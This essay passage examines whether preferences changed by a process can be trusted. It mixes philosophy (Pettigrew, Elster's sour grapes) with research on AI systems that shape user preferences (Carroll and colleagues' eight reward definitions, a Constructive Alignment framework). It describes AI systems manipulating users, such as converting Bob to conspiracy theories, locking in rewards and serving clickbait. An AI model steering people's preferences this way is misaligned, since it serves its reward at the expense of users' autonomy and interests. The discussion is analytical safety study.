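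Burri also questions this guidance with the example of Fernanda, who would like to spend part of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that once retired she would rather give the money to charity. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves with similar values, which favours the portraits, though her later values seem morally better. The theory could also give more weight to selves with morally better values, but people could keep adding such criteria until they got the answer they wanted. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that decision theory can do much better. Ruth can at least use the formula to see that her decision depends on whether her earlier taste deserves more than four ninths of the weight.

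### Suspicion about where a taste came from

Another approach is to ask how the new taste arose. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them. Elster calls a preference that adjusts in this way to what is available an *adaptive preference*. If we judged only by whether the fox gets what he wants, we would conclude that keeping the grapes from him does no harm, since he doesn't want them.

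Ruth might have one. Perhaps the program's calm pictures were all grey and empty, and after ten rounds she decided that calm pictures are dull. This would explain why her rating of the seascape fell from 8 to 5, but not why her rating of the rocks rose from 3 to 9. She could check by spending time with good calm pictures by painters. If she starts to like calm pictures again, she had probably turned against them because the program couldn't make good ones.

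One objection is that almost everyone's tastes adapt to what is available, starting with the food they grew up eating. Adapting can even be wise, as when Stoics and Buddhists deliberately try to want what the world can give them. Elster's defenders can reply that Stoics, unlike the fox, know what they are doing and why. If the fox admitted that he calls the grapes sour only because he can't reach them, he would have no reason left to think they are sour. On this view, Ruth's taste is suspect if it depends on her not knowing how she got it.

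### Eight definitions of a good outcome

Similar disagreements arise when an AI system is supposed to satisfy preferences that it can change. Carroll and colleagues model this with a person who moves between several "cognitive states", which include preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person may judge the same action differently in each state, so a definition of a good outcome must specify which state's judgement counts at each step.

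In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He scores being shown them at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If the system counts how he feels at each moment, the first showing loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so the total is positive by the third step. If only his final judgement counts, the total is positive from the first step, because the converted Bob approves of what the system did to him.

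Counting only Bob's initial judgement protects him as long as he starts in his original state. But if he starts out converted, the result is the same reward lock-in as with Charlie's therapy chatbot, and the system will reconvert him if he changes his mind.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions:

| Definition | How it would judge Ruth's search | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each round by her taste in that round | Can reward making her easier to please |
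| Final reward | Every round by her taste at the end | Places almost no limit on influence |
| Initial reward | Every round by her taste at the start | Can hold her to a taste she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | By the tastes she would have had without the program | Ignores any improvement the program could bring to her taste |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her current taste, provided the program doesn't alter how her taste develops | Often allows only doing nothing |
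| Myopic reward | By her current taste, looking one round ahead | Can still influence her, and the program can't plan |
| Privileged reward | By one taste that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose that taste |
| ParetoUD | By every taste she could reach, each of which must find the program at least as good as having no program | Often allows only doing nothing |

The initial, natural and privileged definitions can also lead a system to change what someone wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to write, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. A system that serves only his initial ambition, not his later preferences, will push him into that life and keep him there, although it makes him miserable.

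The myopic definition also permits some influence. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step may show clickbait because it gets an immediate click, even if the user later loses trust.

The last definition in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, meaning that none of the person's possible selves would rather the system did nothing. "Pareto" means that, among the options that pass this test, the system picks one for which no other option is better for one self without being worse for another.

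Suppose that without the program Ruth would have bought an ordinary calm print, which scores 7 by her earlier taste and 4 by her later taste. A better calm picture from the program, scoring 8 and 5, would pass because it beats the print by both tastes. The harsh picture, scoring 3 and 9, fails because it scores below the print by her earlier taste. The rule therefore protects her from a change she would have hated in advance, but it also rules out one she might later have been very glad of.

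The dilemma arises because the numbers don't show whether a change is good. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can seem desirable when the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. With the same scores, Bob could be someone who dreads opera and comes to love it. A definition will therefore allow both the opera and the conspiracy theories or block both, unless someone judges which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory that resolves this.

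They also acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a preference about which preferences to have. Pettigrew's Giang has such a preference. He values seriousness and doesn't want to stop, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, so he considers spending time with a friend who strikes the right balance. If Ruth had started her search hoping to learn to enjoy harsher art, the change would be part of what she wanted, but she had only asked for a calm picture.

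### Governing how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern how they do it. It criticises ParetoUD for making inaction the likely recommendation in real settings. A system should instead try to improve people's well-being within five limits:

- *Inner coherence* means not setting a person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values against one another. Ruth may enjoy the harsh picture but sleep worse beneath it.
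- *Reflective endorsement* means that she doesn't reject what happened when she looks back from the end.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far her preferences move from where they would otherwise have gone, and how quickly.
- *Epistemic integrity* means not making her more mistaken about facts that affect her preferences, for instance by convincing her that all calm pictures are dull.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* means keeping more options open when it's unclear what she wants. The program might keep some calm pictures on the screen.

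The second limit has the same weakness as final reward. Ruth looks back with her new taste and approves, so the search meets this limit no matter how it changed her. The other limits would have to rule out any manipulation.

Bounded influence is better suited to this, but the proposed formula doesn't quite work as intended. At each step, it measures the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and without it. The system must keep each distance below one limit and the sum of the distances within another. The first limit controls how far preferences can shift, although it is meant to control how fast they change. If that limit were 1 point, Ruth's taste could never be more than a point from where it would have been without the system, even if the change took years.

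The sum also counts a lasting change again at every step. If her taste shifted by 2 points in the first round and then stayed the same, the total after ten rounds would be 20, while the same shift in the tenth round would add only 2. To limit how fast her taste changes, the formula would have to measure how much the distance grows from one step to the next.

Someone also has to decide what would have happened without the system. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the system with minimal intervention or, in education, with a human tutor. Ruth could compare the program with buying a print or with hiring an illustrator, who might also have changed her taste. The paper acknowledges that comparing a system with no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, as with addiction. It doesn't set any of the numerical limits or test the framework on people, so it's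 more useful as a list of things to check than as a way to decide Ruth's case.

### Testing Ruth's new taste

These positions suggest five checks. The results below are invented, but they are mixed in a way that real ones could easily be.

| Question | How Ruth could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does she endorse the process once she knows how it worked? | She reads the log, which shows a misclick in round 4 and hardly any good calm pictures after it | Yes |
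| Does the taste survive a delay? | She rates the pictures again after a month without seeing anything from the search | Yes |
| Does it extend to things made by others? | She rates harsh photographs and paintings before and after the search | Partly: from 3 to 6 on average |
| Would another random start have produced the opposite taste? | Four people with similar baseline ratings breed from different first batches | Often: two come to prefer harsh pictures and two become fonder of calm ones |
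| Did she learn something, or only see harsh pictures repeatedly? | She writes down what she learned, and a similar person reads it without doing the search | Partly: that person's rating of the rocks rises from 3 to 5 |

The first and fourth results conflict most directly. Ruth endorses the process, but two people much like her ended up with the opposite taste, and they might endorse their searches just as sincerely. Either the two who came to like harsh pictures or the two who grew fonder of calm ones might have discovered a taste they already had, but chance seems to have had a lot to do with who ended up where. The fourth result therefore undermines the claim that the program found what Ruth had wanted all along, but it doesn't make her taste worthless. Brenda wouldn't have found God if she had spent that weekend somewhere else, and parents love the children they happen to have. Stanley's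 accidental route from an alien face to a car on Picbreeder was valuable partly because he hadn't planned it.

Her endorsement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because she gives it with her changed taste. It would help to have asked her beforehand whether she would accept a process that might teach her to love harsh pictures. If she would have said no then but says yes now, asking her again won't settle the matter, and she still has to decide how much weight each self deserves. The log is still worth showing her, because she may have inferred that she liked harsh pictures partly from thinking that she kept choosing them over good calm ones. Her liking didn't fall when she learned that there had been hardly any good calm ones. If it had, it would have depended on a mistake, much as the fox's did.

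The delay shows only that the taste lasts. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories wouldn't be legitimate even if he believed them for the rest of his life. A well-founded taste can also fade, as when a grieving person loves a bleak picture for a few months.

The third and fifth checks can also disagree. Suppose Ruth loves her picture because she eventually noticed a small lit window among the rocks. She has learned something real about that picture, but this gives her no reason to like other people's harsh pictures, so her taste would fail the third check and pass the fifth. If she had only got used to strong contrast, her taste could pass the third check and fail the fifth, because the habit might carry over to photographs and paintings by other people.

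Repetition and learning are also hard to separate because people often notice things, such as the faults in Kinkade's paintings, by looking again. Ruth's score rose by 6 points, while the score of the person who read her notes rose by 2, which suggests that what she could put into words explains only part of the change. The rest could come from exposure and choosing, or from something she learned to see but couldn't describe.

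How much these doubts matter depends on what is at stake. *Constructive Alignment* argues that safeguards should become stricter as a system's influence grows. If an AI therapist had led Ruth to want less contact with her friends, while people like her had ended up wanting more after a different first conversation, she would have good reason to stop using it. That would be true even if she were content. She can more easily change her mind about a picture. She has good reason to hang the harsh picture, because she will be the one looking at it and she still likes it after a month's break and reading the log. She could keep the seascape in a cupboard and swap the two for a few weeks in the spring to find out whether she sleeps better under the seascape.
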